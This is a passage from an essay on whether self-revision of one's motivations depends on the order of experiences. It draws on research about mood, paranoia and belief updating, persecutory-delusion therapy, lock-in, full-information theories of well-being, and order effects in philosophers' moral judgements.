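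The timing of a delay also matters. Andrade and Ariely's students had a 20-minute break after their first decision, but the effect of the mood outlasted it. Forming an opinion can be enough to make a mood's effect last. In experiments by Pocheptsova and Novemsky, which Andrade and Ariely describe, a mood affected later choices only if people had evaluated the thing while they were still in the mood. So a person who drafts an edit in anger and signs it a day later may get little protection from the delay, because they have already made up their mind. Putting the draft away and starting again from a blank page would be safer.

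A right to cancel afterward is a poor substitute for a waiting period before the change, because a person who has deleted their doubts has also lost much of what would have made them cancel. American law gives buyers three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales. This works for a vacuum cleaner because the purchase doesn't change what the buyer wants in a vacuum cleaner.

People are bad at predicting what they will want in a different state, which the economist George Loewenstein calls the hot-cold empathy gap. Asking the angry person how they will feel next week is therefore not enough. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. Among workers who would receive it just after lunch, when they would probably be full, 42% of those who were hungry when asked chose something unhealthy, compared with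 26% of those who were not. Hunger is simpler than anger, and these workers had been both hungry and full thousands of times. Someone who has never been this angry before has even less experience on which to base a prediction.

The gap runs in both directions, so the calm person can misjudge too. They may have forgotten how the insult felt, and with it a good reason to object to how their colleague treats them. The parent who shouted over the spilled drink should also wait, since shame can be a passing mood too. If they removed their anger that night, they might find it easier to be patient with their daughter, but they might also let the colleague take the credit again.

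## A paranoid person rewrites their motivations

A paranoid person may never make a first edit. Suppose they know nothing about the company behind the editing tool, and their sister, who has used it, keeps urging them to try it. They wonder what she gains by persuading them, and they refuse, so their suspicion stays as it was, along with everything else they might have changed. They have reached an endpoint if they are content to be suspicious, but if they long to worry less and won't let anything alter their mind, they are stuck, because they still want to revise.

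Suppose instead that they trust the tool but not the people around them. Everyone who hurt them was once close to them, so they use the tool to reduce their trust in friends. A week later, their sister tells them they have become cold. This would have troubled them before the edit, but now it sounds like an attempt to make them lower their guard, and they edit themselves again so that such remarks no longer bother them.

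In a third version, the person is tired of rereading messages for hidden threats and decides that their suspicion is what needs fixing. They start with a change they can check themselves, such as sleeping better. When nothing bad happens, they risk a slightly larger one.

### How distrust protects itself

Anger often fades on its own, and a friend can argue with an angry person about what the colleague really did. People often learn from others that they have misjudged someone, but a distrustful person discounts what others say, even friends. A waiting period would do little for someone who was just as suspicious the next day.

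Reassurance can make a suspicious person less confident. Three people each think there is a 30% chance that the editing tool is safe, and an adviser tells them that it is. The first person thinks advisers say this 90% of the time when a tool is safe and 10% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, their confidence rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. The second thinks advisers say it 90% of the time either way, so their confidence stays at 30%. The third suspects a plot and thinks advisers say it 90% of the time when a tool is dangerous but only 50% of the time when it is safe, so their confidence falls to about 19%. If a second adviser independently says the same thing, the first person's confidence rises to 97% and the third's falls to 12%. Their conclusions diverge on the same evidence, even though each person reasons correctly from what they believe about advisers.

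Real paranoia seems to involve more than a low opinion of advisers. The review *Tracking and changing beliefs during social interaction* describes an experiment by Seow and Gillan in which people low in paranoia gave less weight to social information when they were warned that bad advice was intentional. People high in paranoia gave it similar weight whether or not the bad advice was supposed to be intentional. *Altered Perception of Environmental Volatility During Social Learning in Emerging Psychosis*, a small study of 56 people, found that patients in a first episode of psychosis and people at high risk of psychosis adapted less well than healthy people when an adviser's intentions changed. A paranoid editor might therefore be equally slow to notice when an adviser becomes trustworthy and when one stops being so.

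### Suspicion in a game of cards

Paranoia is an excessive concern that other people intend harm, and mild forms are common. *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating* (Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of over 7,000 people in which nearly 20% had at times in the past year believed that people were against them. The researchers wanted to know whether paranoid people also learn differently when no other people are involved.

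The experiment used a game with three decks of cards. On each of 160 turns, a player chose a deck and either won 100 points or lost 50. In the main version, the decks at first won 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. They swapped odds whenever a player had picked the best deck on nine of ten consecutive turns, and again after every 40 turns. Players knew that the best deck might change, but not when, so to do well they had to distinguish bad luck from a real change. Halfway through, without warning, the odds became 80%, 40% and 20%, which made the decks harder to tell apart.

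Thirty-two people, some of them psychiatric patients, played in the laboratory, and 11 of the 32 scored high on paranoia. Another 307 people played one of four versions online. Across the online versions, the more paranoid players switched decks right after a win about 12% of the time, compared with 6% for the others. The two groups did not differ reliably in how often they stayed with a deck after a loss, so the paranoid players were not simply more sensitive to losing.

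Reed and colleagues then fitted the hierarchical Gaussian filter to each player's choices. This model represents a learner with beliefs at three levels: whether the last card won, how good each deck is, and how changeable the game is. Four of its parameters describe how these beliefs start and how they change.

| Parameter | What it describes | More paranoid players |
|---|---|---|
| μ₃⁰ | How changeable the player expects the game to be at the start | Higher |
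| κ | How strongly a sense that the game is changing alters the player's view of the decks | Higher |
| ω₂ | How fast the player revises their view of the decks in response to ordinary variation | Lower |
| ω₃ | How readily the player revises their view of how changeable the game is | Lower |

On this account, paranoid players expect upheaval, mistake bad luck for upheaval, and are slow to learn that the game is steadier than they thought. A self-editor like this might revise themselves often. They might drop an edit that was working because they expected it to stop working, try another, and drop that too, without ever questioning the expectation.

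Some parts of this pattern have much better support than others. Only the result for κ survived separate controls for demographics, mental health and cognitive ability, and it appeared only in the online version where the game became harder halfway through. When Reed and colleagues simulated players with known parameters, the model recovered ω₂ well (correlation 0.70) and κ modestly (0.31), but it did not reliably recover the two parameters that concern changeability itself (0.19 and 0.17). In the laboratory, only the less paranoid players clearly revised their expectation of change in the second half. In the matching online version, both groups revised it by about the same amount. The idea that paranoid people cling to a belief in an unstable world would matter most for self-revision, but it has the weakest support.

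The team also reanalysed data from rats given repeated doses of methamphetamine, a drug that can make people paranoid. In a version of the task with food as the reward, seven of these rats showed a similar pattern when compared with ten given salt water. This is some evidence that whatever causes paranoia also changes learning, though nobody can tell whether a rat feels persecuted.

### Later tests of the card game

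Later studies have repeated the basic finding several times. In *Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks protects paranoid individuals*, 831 people played with decks and 707 with pictures of collaborators, and the link with paranoia appeared again. Players' beliefs about the game did not differ between the two versions. *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents* also found more switching after wins among paranoid people, but no difference between people at clinical risk of psychosis and comparison groups. *Excessive Switching in OCD and Paranoia Arises From Different Deficits in Belief-Updating* reports that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder also switch excessively, but for a different reason.

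The largest setback came from Barnby, Mehta and Moutoussis (2022), in *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia*. Nearly 700 people in Britain played a shorter game, with 60 turns and one reversal. After adjusting for age, sex, reasoning ability and understanding of the task, the researchers found that paranoid players did not switch more after wins overall, although they still did after the reversal. Barnby and colleagues point out that one reversal may have given players too little time to come to expect change.

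The same people also played a game with a partner who either split ten points equally or kept them all. Halfway through, a mostly fair partner became mostly unfair, or the reverse. More paranoid players rated the partner as more intent on harming them, and they changed these ratings less when the partner's behaviour changed. They rated the partner's self-interest no differently from other players. The model that best fitted the ratings suggests that paranoid players explained a change in behaviour by self-interest and largely kept their belief that the partner meant harm. For example, they might decide that a partner who started sharing was less greedy but could still mean them harm. Barnby and colleagues nevertheless predict that paranoid people may need longer to judge a partner and eventually reach the same conclusions as everyone else. A game of 20 rounds is too short to test whether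 they would converge in this way.

Carelessness could explain some of the online results. Most people report few symptoms of mental illness, so someone who ticks boxes at random looks unusually ill, and someone who clicks decks at random will often abandon a winning one. Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023), in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, gave 386 people a similar game with three options. Improbable questionnaire answers identified 22% of them as careless, while poor play identified only 7%. False links between symptoms and play disappeared when the researchers excluded the people with improbable answers. The study did not measure paranoia, and carelessness can't explain the results from Reed and colleagues' rats. It also fits badly with *Different learning aberrations*. Careless answers should have inflated scores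 for depression and hallucinations too, but several measures of these had no relation to switching.

People who expect upheaval need not act on that expectation. In *Self-Reflection Protects Behavior from Volatile Beliefs Linked to Paranoia*, Suthaharan, Castiello and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 2020 data from 486 players, using a language model to score how coherently the players described their own strategies. A stronger expectation of change was associated with a 22-point rise in switching after wins among players with low scores, but only a 7-point rise among those with high scores. This is weak evidence that keeping a diary of their edits would help a paranoid person. The overall test of whether reflection altered the relationship was not significant (*p* = 0.12), and the published confidence interval for the 15-point difference, about 7 to 13 points, doesn't contain the estimate. Paranoid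 players also wrote shorter answers, which could reflect low effort as easily as poor insight.

Events can also change the starting state. *Tracking and changing beliefs* reports that people became more paranoid and revised their beliefs more erratically in the first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic, and that paranoia rose less in American states that locked down more proactively. Someone who first opened the editing tool in April 2020 might have started out more suspicious than they would have been a few months earlier.

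### Learning to feel safe

The most severe form of paranoia is the persecutory delusion, a firm and unfounded belief that others intend to harm the person who holds it. If distrust always prevented its own correction, we would expect treatment for these delusions to fail. The psychologist Daniel Freeman and his colleagues designed a therapy on the theory that worry, poor sleep, low self-confidence and protective habits keep a delusion going. For example, a man who believes his neighbours plan to attack him may stay indoors and conclude that this has kept him safe. He has to go out and come home unharmed to learn otherwise.

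Seven of the 11 patients in an early series no longer held their delusion after treatment, but the series had no comparison group. Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021) then ran a randomised trial with 130 patients, reported in *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*. All had held a persecutory delusion for at least three months, and nearly a third were 100% certain of it. Almost all were taking antipsychotic drugs, and their usual care continued.

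Half received the therapy and half received befriending, in which a psychologist behaved like a good friend and talked mostly about everyday topics. The same nine psychologists gave both treatments, in roughly weekly sessions over six months. This was a demanding comparison, because in two earlier trials standard cognitive behavioural therapy had done no better than befriending by the end of treatment. A patient counted as recovered if their conviction in the delusion fell below 50%, meaning they doubted it more than they believed it.

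| | Feeling Safe | Befriending |
|---|---|---|
| Average conviction at the start | 87% | 86% |
| Average conviction at 6 months | 49% | 60% |
| Average conviction at 12 months | 50% | 59% |
| Recovered at 6 months | 50.8% | 34.9% |
| Recovered at 12 months | 46.6% | 34.9% |

The difference in average conviction was statistically significant at six months but not at twelve, and the difference in recovery was not significant at either point (*p* = 0.07 and 0.24). The overall severity of the delusions fell significantly more with the therapy than with befriending at both points. So the therapy probably did more than befriending, but it is unclear how much more. It is also unclear how much befriending achieved, because every group had extra sessions. The trial admitted only people with strong convictions, and some of those convictions would probably have weakened anyway.

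Even so, many people moved out of a state that tends to maintain itself, and most of the improvement remained six months after treatment ended. The therapy also seems to have made patients more open to correction. Their average estimate of the chance that they were mistaken about the delusion rose from 19% to 48% with the therapy, and from 20% to 37% with befriending. Only one patient completed the module on reasoning, so formal lessons in weighing evidence can't explain the change.

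The procedure suited distrustful people well. According to *Learning How to Improve the Treatment of Persecutory Delusions*, a later analysis of the trial, patients chose which problems to work on and in what order. Most began with worry, sleep or self-confidence. Only seven began by testing their fears directly, but 56 of the 64 eventually did so. The imagined person follows a similar order, sleeping better first and risking larger edits later. The trial did not compare different orders, so we can't tell from it whether starting gently made the difference.

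The study also can't show what would happen to someone who refuses every edit, because all the patients had agreed to take part. Of those offered the therapy, 97% attended at least six sessions. The hardest step for a paranoid person may be letting anyone begin, and an outside veto over their edits would face the same difficulty.

The trial measured beliefs about danger, and a man who stops fearing his neighbours may still care about all the same things. This gives some reason to expect convergence. If a paranoid person and a trusting one disagree only about who is dangerous, full information would remove the disagreement. But years of suspicion could change values too. Someone who relied only on themselves for safety might come to love self-reliance for its own sake and want to keep it after the fear had gone.

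### Making a revision permanent

The person who stopped minding their sister's remarks could still undo the edit, but probably never will. In the Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill describes a similar case in politics, where people in power could change course but won't, and treats it as a central example of lock-in. He favours a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which something becomes locked in when uncertainty about its long-run outcome falls sharply. By that definition, an edit can lock a person in even if they are still able to undo it.

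Lock-in can also happen gradually. MacAskill imagines a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty more. Similarly, a paranoid person might ban all edits to their motivations for a month, and spend that month so isolated that a year-long ban seems wise.

People might also make their values permanent for reasons other than fear. Besides the zealot who makes their faith unshakeable, MacAskill imagines a political extremist who chooses an irrevocable preference for one party to prove their loyalty. More moderate people might face social pressure to make themselves permanently unable to tolerate views their community condemns. MacAskill also observes that leaving a society's values open to change can seem reckless, since a liberal democracy might one day turn fascist. An individual could reason the same way about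 their future self.

There are good reasons to doubt that many people would go through with it. Believers generally hold a creed because they think it is true. If they are confident of that, they have little reason to fear new evidence, and if they aren't, they risk making a mistake permanent. Party loyalists have a further problem, because parties change. Someone who made their loyalty permanent would have to keep supporting the party even if it abandoned every policy they joined it for. The paranoid person may want to lock in their motivations more than anyone, but they have to trust whoever made the tool for doing it.

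But even a rare choice can become common if nobody reverses it. Suppose that each year 1% of the people who are still open to revision lock themselves in. About half will be locked in after 70 years and about 95% after 300, which matters if people live much longer than they do now. This assumes that everyone still open to revision is equally likely to do this each year. If nine people in ten would never do it, the locked-in share would stop at 10%, however long people lived.

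## A person who samples every life before choosing

The curious, angry and paranoid people all revised themselves without knowing enough. The curious one could not tell what a year in a monastery would be like, and the paranoid one may have been wrong about their sister's motives. Philosophers often set this problem aside by imagining the same person with full information. One would naturally expect someone who eventually learns everything to finish in the same place, whatever they learn first.

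Everyday experience partly supports this expectation. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) describes a thirsty person who wants a drink until learning that the glass contains poison, and someone who wants to see a man hanged until learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. Several philosophers have based theories of a person's good on changes like these. In 1979 Richard Brandt asked what people would still want after repeatedly and vividly confronting their desires with the available information.

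Peter Railton proposed a more demanding version in 1986. On his theory, what is good for someone is what they would want their actual self to want if they had full and vivid information about their situation and reasoned without mistakes. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why the theory refers to the actual self. A labourer with no schooling might, if fully informed, know the joy of proving theorems and want to spend the day on a hard maths problem. This would not benefit the labourer as they are now, so Railton treats the informed self as an adviser to the actual self.

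Railton allows different people's informed selves to want different things, so his theory would not require the angry and the curious person to converge. But the theory is much less useful if one person's informed selves also disagree, depending on how they became informed. For them to agree, learning would have to work like the urn in the first section, where the order of past draws makes no difference.

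### One woman, two lives

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) opens with the choice between a secular life and a religious one. Suppose Ines can live both for forty years before she decides. Full information might include whether God exists, which could settle the choice, so suppose also that the facts permit a religious life without requiring it. Shemmer uses such a conversion as an example.

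Ines lives both a religious and a secular life before choosing between them, and her choice depends on which she lives first. If she starts with the religious life, she comes to love getting up before dawn to sing with the others. Her free Sundays in the secular life then feel empty, so she chooses the convent. If she starts with the secular life, she spends forty years picking her own work and arguing with her friends. When she then enters the convent, obedience makes her feel like a child, so she chooses the secular life.

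Here the first life determines her choice, but the most recent one could just as easily count for more. Let a number from 0 to 1 represent how much Ines values devotion, starting at 0.5. The religious life moves it halfway to 1, and the secular life moves it halfway to 0. If the religious life comes first, the number rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If it comes second, the number falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. If she chooses the convent whenever the number ends above 0.5, she chooses it only when the religious life comes second.

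If she sampled both lives again and again, the order would still matter in this model. The number would end up alternating between one third and two thirds, depending on which life came last. The effect of her starting point would fade, though. Two women who began at 0.2 and 0.8 and sampled the lives in the same order would be 0.15 apart after one round and about 0.04 apart after two.

If each life instead added or subtracted a fixed 0.2, Ines would finish at 0.5 in either order. The example therefore shows only that full information doesn't guarantee a single endpoint. Experiments would have to test whether real people respond to order in this way.

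### The same facts, taken in differently

J. David Velleman objected to Brandt's theory in 1988, arguing that the same facts can produce different desires depending on how a person represents them. Loeb argued along similar lines. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). Denny knows that $10,000 given to a malaria charity can be expected to save several lives, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give the money away. But he could also imagine the piano more vividly, with his daughter learning to play it. Even if he were told to imagine everything vividly, he would still have to decide how long to spend on each thing and which to imagine last.

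*Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell, 2006) quotes a related point from Velleman. Nobody can know everything, so a person who did would need a very different mind, and many different alterations could produce one. Carlsmith imagines one result, a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain. This being recommends a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which he says is a bit like happiness, but he admits that he can't explain it. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies. It is hard to say whether the being has seen something precious or lost touch with what Carlsmith cares about, and a different alteration might have produced a being who preferred the puppies.

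### Remembering every life, or forgetting each one

David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach was unworkable. To compare lives properly, a person would have to know what each is like to someone living it. Sobel considered one chooser who lives the lives in turn and remembers them all, and another who forgets each life before the next begins.

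The chooser who remembers can live only the first life as it would normally be lived. Campbell gives the example of President Kennedy's assassination, which would shock such a person only once, however many lives included it. As Sobel (2009) later put it in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, someone who has already kissed many people can't find out what another first kiss would have been like. Similarly, if Ines enters the convent remembering forty years of secular life, she learns what it is like to be a convert, but not what it is like to have known nothing else. Reversing the order would spoil her experience of secular life instead.

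Forgetting each life before the next solves this problem, because every life then seems to Ines like her first. But she can't choose until the memories come back. She would then remember one life in which she was certain that God heard her and another in which she was equally certain that nobody did. Sobel doubted that one consciousness could hold all these memories.

The choice also depends on which Ines gets the memories. If it is Ines at twenty, before any sampling, the order of the lives may no longer matter, but her character at twenty does. Sobel called this the problem of too many voices, since a person's informed selves at 5, 20 and 50 might give different advice. Forgetting therefore replaces dependence on order with dependence on the starting state. For example, an angry person who got all their memories back on the evening of the insult would still be furious when they chose.

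### No neutral chooser

Rosati saw a more basic problem, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper by contrasting the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream. Someone who eats liquorice ice cream instead of peach keeps the same tastes. But choosing between a life spent attending closely to other people's feelings and one spent ignoring them would affect how sensitive a person became. A person needs sympathy to appreciate the first life fully and must lack it to be at ease in the second. A chooser changeable enough to switch between the two would have no character of their own on which to base a preference. But a settled character would affect how the chooser experienced both lives and which one they chose.

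Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that such a chooser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to theories that require the chooser to have all the information there is. A theory based on what a person would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing might avoid her arguments. This is a fair reply, but it allows path dependence again, because what Ines is capable of understanding after forty years in a convent may differ from what she could have understood before.

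Rosati also asked why anyone should take such a chooser's advice. An unsympathetic person may not care what their sympathetic adviser wants for them, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order what an imaginary chocolate-loving self would order. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) defends full information by counting a person's ideals about what kind of person to be among their motivations. A hot-tempered person would then have a reason of their own to listen to a calm adviser if they wished they were calmer, but not if they were proud of their temper.

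Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), worried more generally that full information removes limits that help shape people's capacity to value things at all. People may cherish a marriage partly because it means giving up other lives. Someone who remembered living a thousand marriages might find it hard to care about any of them in that way.

### The novel that makes egoists

Much of what people value comes from whom they meet and what they read. Carlsmith imagines someone who meets Suzy, a lover of the Stoics and cryptocurrency, and is soon living with her, reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians. He suggests that such accidents might still matter even if the person eventually had every experience and read every book, because the earlier experiences might change how they respond to books Suzy would never have recommended.

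Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert them too. They would call this brainwashing before reading the book, but say afterwards that it had opened their eyes. Their later approval doesn't settle which description is right, because it is a case of self-endorsement. But a person who has to know everything before choosing would still have to read the book.

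The novel's effect might depend on the order of reading. An altruist who read it at nineteen might never form the friendships that would have made it unconvincing at sixty. If the novel converted everyone whenever they read it, all orders would converge on egoism, but that would not reassure an altruist. Carlsmith raises a more extreme possibility, in which one such idea captures every version of a person on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it.

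One might try to exclude influences like this. Carlsmith considers a test, suggested in discussion with Carl Shulman, that counts against any persuasion that would have worked whatever its content. This would rule out an orator who could talk people into anything. But it would also count against people's attachment to their home town, since they would have grown attached to another town if they had been born there. And it would not exclude the novel if the novel works because of its content.

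More facts may not help. If a person can't work out what to want for its own sake from some of the facts, they won't be able to from all of them either, an argument that goes back to David Hume. Carlsmith asks, for example, why a calm judgement should count for more than a heated one. An angry person may know exactly the same facts after calming down.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, explains when facts about one's own future would help someone choose. Someone who wants to marry only if they would still be glad of it afterwards will change their mind if they learn that they wouldn't be. But someone who wants to be honest usually wants this even if they would later become dishonest and not mind, so learning that they would one day be content as a liar gives them no reason now to want to become one.

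### Pooling the answers

One response is to accept that the endpoint depends on the order in which lives are sampled, and to average the endpoints across orders. For Ines the average of 0.375 and 0.625 is 0.5, which leaves her undecided. With more lives an average would usually favour one of them, but she would have to choose how to weight the orders. Ten lives can be sampled in 3,628,800 orders. Counting them all equally seems fair, but someone might reasonably give more weight to those that start with the life she was born into.

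Voting raises similar questions. Suppose three informed versions of Ines rank a religious life, a secular life and a life in the theatre. The first ranks them in that order. The second puts the secular life first, then the theatre, then religion, and the third puts the theatre first, then religion, then the secular life. Two of the three prefer religion to the secular life, two prefer the secular life to the theatre, and two prefer the theatre to religion. So whichever life wins, two of the three versions prefer the same alternative to it.

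Averaging or voting across versions of Ines who lived the lives in different orders can give her a recommendation that does not depend on any one order. But the versions still disagree, and each would keep her own values if left alone, so these methods help Ines cope with path dependence but do not remove it.

A more cautious approach is to count only the conclusions reached in every order of sampling. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his informed selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximising the amount of helium. If none of the plausible ones would want him to torture cats, he can call torturing cats a mistake without deciding among them. This approach also works under path dependence, but it works best on choices that few people find difficult, such as rejecting a life of eating bricks, which Ines could already do.

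Even unanimous preferences can be hard to interpret. The numbers below come from an example by Bykvist, applied here to Ines. A positive number means she favours a life, a negative number means she dislikes it, and zero means she is indifferent.

| Where Ines is when she judges | Religious life | Secular life |
|---|---|---|
| In the religious life | 0 | −2 |
| In the secular life | 8 | 6 |

She prefers the religious life from both positions, so under a rule of following unanimous preferences she should enter the convent. But she would be indifferent to her life there, whereas she would favour the secular life while living it. If a life is good for someone only when they favour it while living it, the secular life is good for her and the religious life is not. Bykvist resolves this conflict by keeping the rule about favouring the life one is leading and rejecting the idea that preferences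 between two lives decide which is better.

### Judging each life from the inside

A careful test of ice cream flavours also has to account for order, since toothpaste can spoil the first flavour. Testers vary the order and have people clean their palates. Sobel, who had earlier criticised theories based on informed desire, uses this example to defend them. He argues that the purpose of full information is to give people an accurate forecast of what they are choosing. Someone who wants a thing only because they picture it wrongly does not, in a sense, want that thing.

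This gives a principled reason to dismiss some effects of order. If Ines dislikes the convent only because she arrived exhausted from her previous life, she has misjudged what it would be like, and a better procedure would correct her. But two versions of Ines could both know exactly what the convent is like, and one could love it while the other did not. An accurate forecast therefore removes only the path dependence that comes from mistakes. Sobel did not claim that this paper answered all his earlier objections.

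Campbell removes path dependence more completely by asking an imaginary judge only which lives felt more satisfying, not which they want. The judge lives each life from the inside with no memory of the others, then remembers them all and compares them in pairs as often as necessary. A life scores two points for each win and one for each tie. Since the satisfaction is already part of each life, Campbell expects every competent judge to produce roughly the same ranking, whatever their own values.

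If lives can be compared in this way, neither the order of sampling nor the judge's starting state should matter. But judges who agree about how lives feel may still disagree about what to value. Campbell points out that a serial killer's life might be the most satisfying one open to somebody. Most people would reject that life even if they accepted the ranking, and their reasons could still depend on the path they had taken.

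Sobel returned to his 1994 objections in a postscript published in 2016. According to Bramble's review of *From Valuing to Value*, the book in which it appeared, Sobel now thought that a chooser might not have to hold every life in mind at once, because a series of comparisons between pairs might be enough, without comparing every life with every other. But the result could then depend on the order of the comparisons again. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a woman prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she compares the first two and then sets the winner against the third, she ends up in Los Angeles. If she starts with San Francisco and Los Angeles, she ends up in New York.

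Sobel also suggests avoiding comparisons altogether by scoring a life on how far it satisfies the preferences the person has while living it, say 74%. Ines would then not need to sample lives in sequence. Bramble doubts that people's preferences about their own lives can be well informed if they know little about the alternatives. This method also has a problem if people can edit their motivations, because someone with 74 of their 100 preferences satisfied could delete the other 26 and score 100%. Two people who began with different preferences could both do this and get perfect scores while valuing entirely different things.

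### If there is a right answer

All these replies assume that a person's informed wants make things good for them. Moral realists think that some things are worth caring about regardless of what anyone wants, and that people who reflect well find out which. Sobel describes how David Enoch illustrates the difference with a watch. People charge its battery because there is a correct time, which the watch may fail to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, charging the battery could not make the watch more accurate.

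On the realist view, the order in which people learn about value should matter no more than the order in which they learn mathematics. A student can learn either algebra or geometry first and still work out that the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees. If Ines would reach incompatible beliefs about what matters depending on which life she tried first, at least one of those beliefs would be mistaken. Realists can also explain why it seems troubling that someone's deepest values might depend on which book they read first. Such dependence suggests that the person's judgement was responding to something other than what matters.

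Bramble gives another reason to take realism seriously. He thinks someone who knows everything about an innocent person's condition and is still unmoved by it has made a mistake, either by missing a fact about value or by responding to it in the wrong way. Anyone who agrees should doubt that a want is beyond criticism just because it is informed. A realist could likewise say that if egoism is false, the novel misled its readers, even though every sentence in it was true.

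Realism alone does not imply that people will converge. In a reply to a comment on the essay, Carlsmith distinguishes a form of realism on which idealised attitudes always converge on what is valuable from a form on which they may miss it. Only the first removes path dependence. On the second, one of Ines's endpoints may be correct, but she could still reach the other and stay there. Both lives might also be equally good, in which case she could choose either without being wrong.

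A realist could make convergence true by definition, by calling reflection correct only if it reaches the truth. But then people who reflect correctly agree only because anyone who disagrees doesn't count. To make a claim about people, the realist has to describe correct reflection in a way that others could recognise without already knowing the answer. People can check a watch against other clocks or the sun, but the main way to check values seems to be further reflection, which may have been shaped by the same books and experiences as the values themselves.

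If a realist could describe such a procedure, and people could follow it, the curious, the angry and the paranoid person would all come to agree about what matters, wherever they started, which is more than Railton promises. They might still find it hard to know when they had reached the right view, since a reader converted by the novel would feel just as sure.

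## Experiments that change only the order or the rules of reflection

Researchers can test whether order affects moral judgment by giving many people the same two moral problems and randomly choosing which one each person sees first. If the two groups' answers differ by too much to be luck, the order caused the difference. Ines's case can't be tested this way, because she would have to live forty years in a convent and forty outside it in both orders.

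### The same dilemmas in two orders

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman varied the order in which people judged cases about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people unless someone acts. In Switch, a bystander can divert the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can stop it only by shoving a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Most people think pushing is worse. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that judgements of such cases depended on which one people saw first, and that order swayed professional philosophers about as much as everyone else.

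In a follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or a new case, Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops someone through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

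| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

Ratings of Switch changed most with order. On average, people who saw it first rated flipping the switch mildly good, while those who saw it after Push or Drop rated it very slightly bad. Someone who has just condemned the push may feel bound to condemn the switch too, but approving of the switch doesn't seem to make people feel bound to approve of the push. As a result, 45% of people gave Push and Switch the same rating when Push came first, but only 24% did when Switch came first.

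This order effect could be reasonable, since a person who sees Push first may notice something about killing one to save five that they would otherwise have missed, and apply it to Switch. That defense is less convincing for the philosophers, 77% of whom already knew these dilemmas and had little left to learn from them.

### Experts and slow thinkers

Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds after each case and were asked to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first dilemma, compared with 49 for the rest. The extra thought changed their answers, since 39% of them rated the two dilemmas equally, compared with 54% of the others. The extra thought did not detectably reduce the effect of order.

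Expertise didn't reduce the order effect either. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about these cases were no less susceptible than those who didn't. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The shift among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%, but with only 99 specialists, the difference between the two shifts could be due to chance.

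Wording also affected the philosophers' answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave them disaster problems like the disease question that Lerner and Keltner used. 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, but only 32% did when the same outcomes were described as lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

*Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, describes a more general version of this problem. Across six studies with 719 people, the act that people judged more moral of two could change depending on how they were asked. Any procedure for self-revision has to ask its questions in some form, so it can't avoid this influence by asking about one thing at a time or about everything together.

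These experiments show that a doctorate or a short pause is not enough to make moral judgements independent of order. They don't show what a year of thought would do, since even the reflective group spent less than two minutes on a typical dilemma. The effect may also be closer to instability than to path dependence, since a philosopher who condemned flipping the switch on Tuesday because Push came first might well approve of it on Friday if Switch came first.

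### From judgements to principles

Order would matter more if it also influenced people's general principles, because people use those to judge new cases. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a foreseen side effect. This can explain why Push seems worse than Switch. In Push, the hiker's body stops the boxcar, whereas in Switch the harm to the person on the sidetrack is a side effect.

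At the end of the 2012 experiment, after participants had seen all the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them about the doctrine. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. The researchers had also varied the order of a pair of cases about moral luck, which concerns whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely. When both pairs came in the order that favoured treating the cases differently, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. Among philosophers with doctorates who specialised or were competent in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

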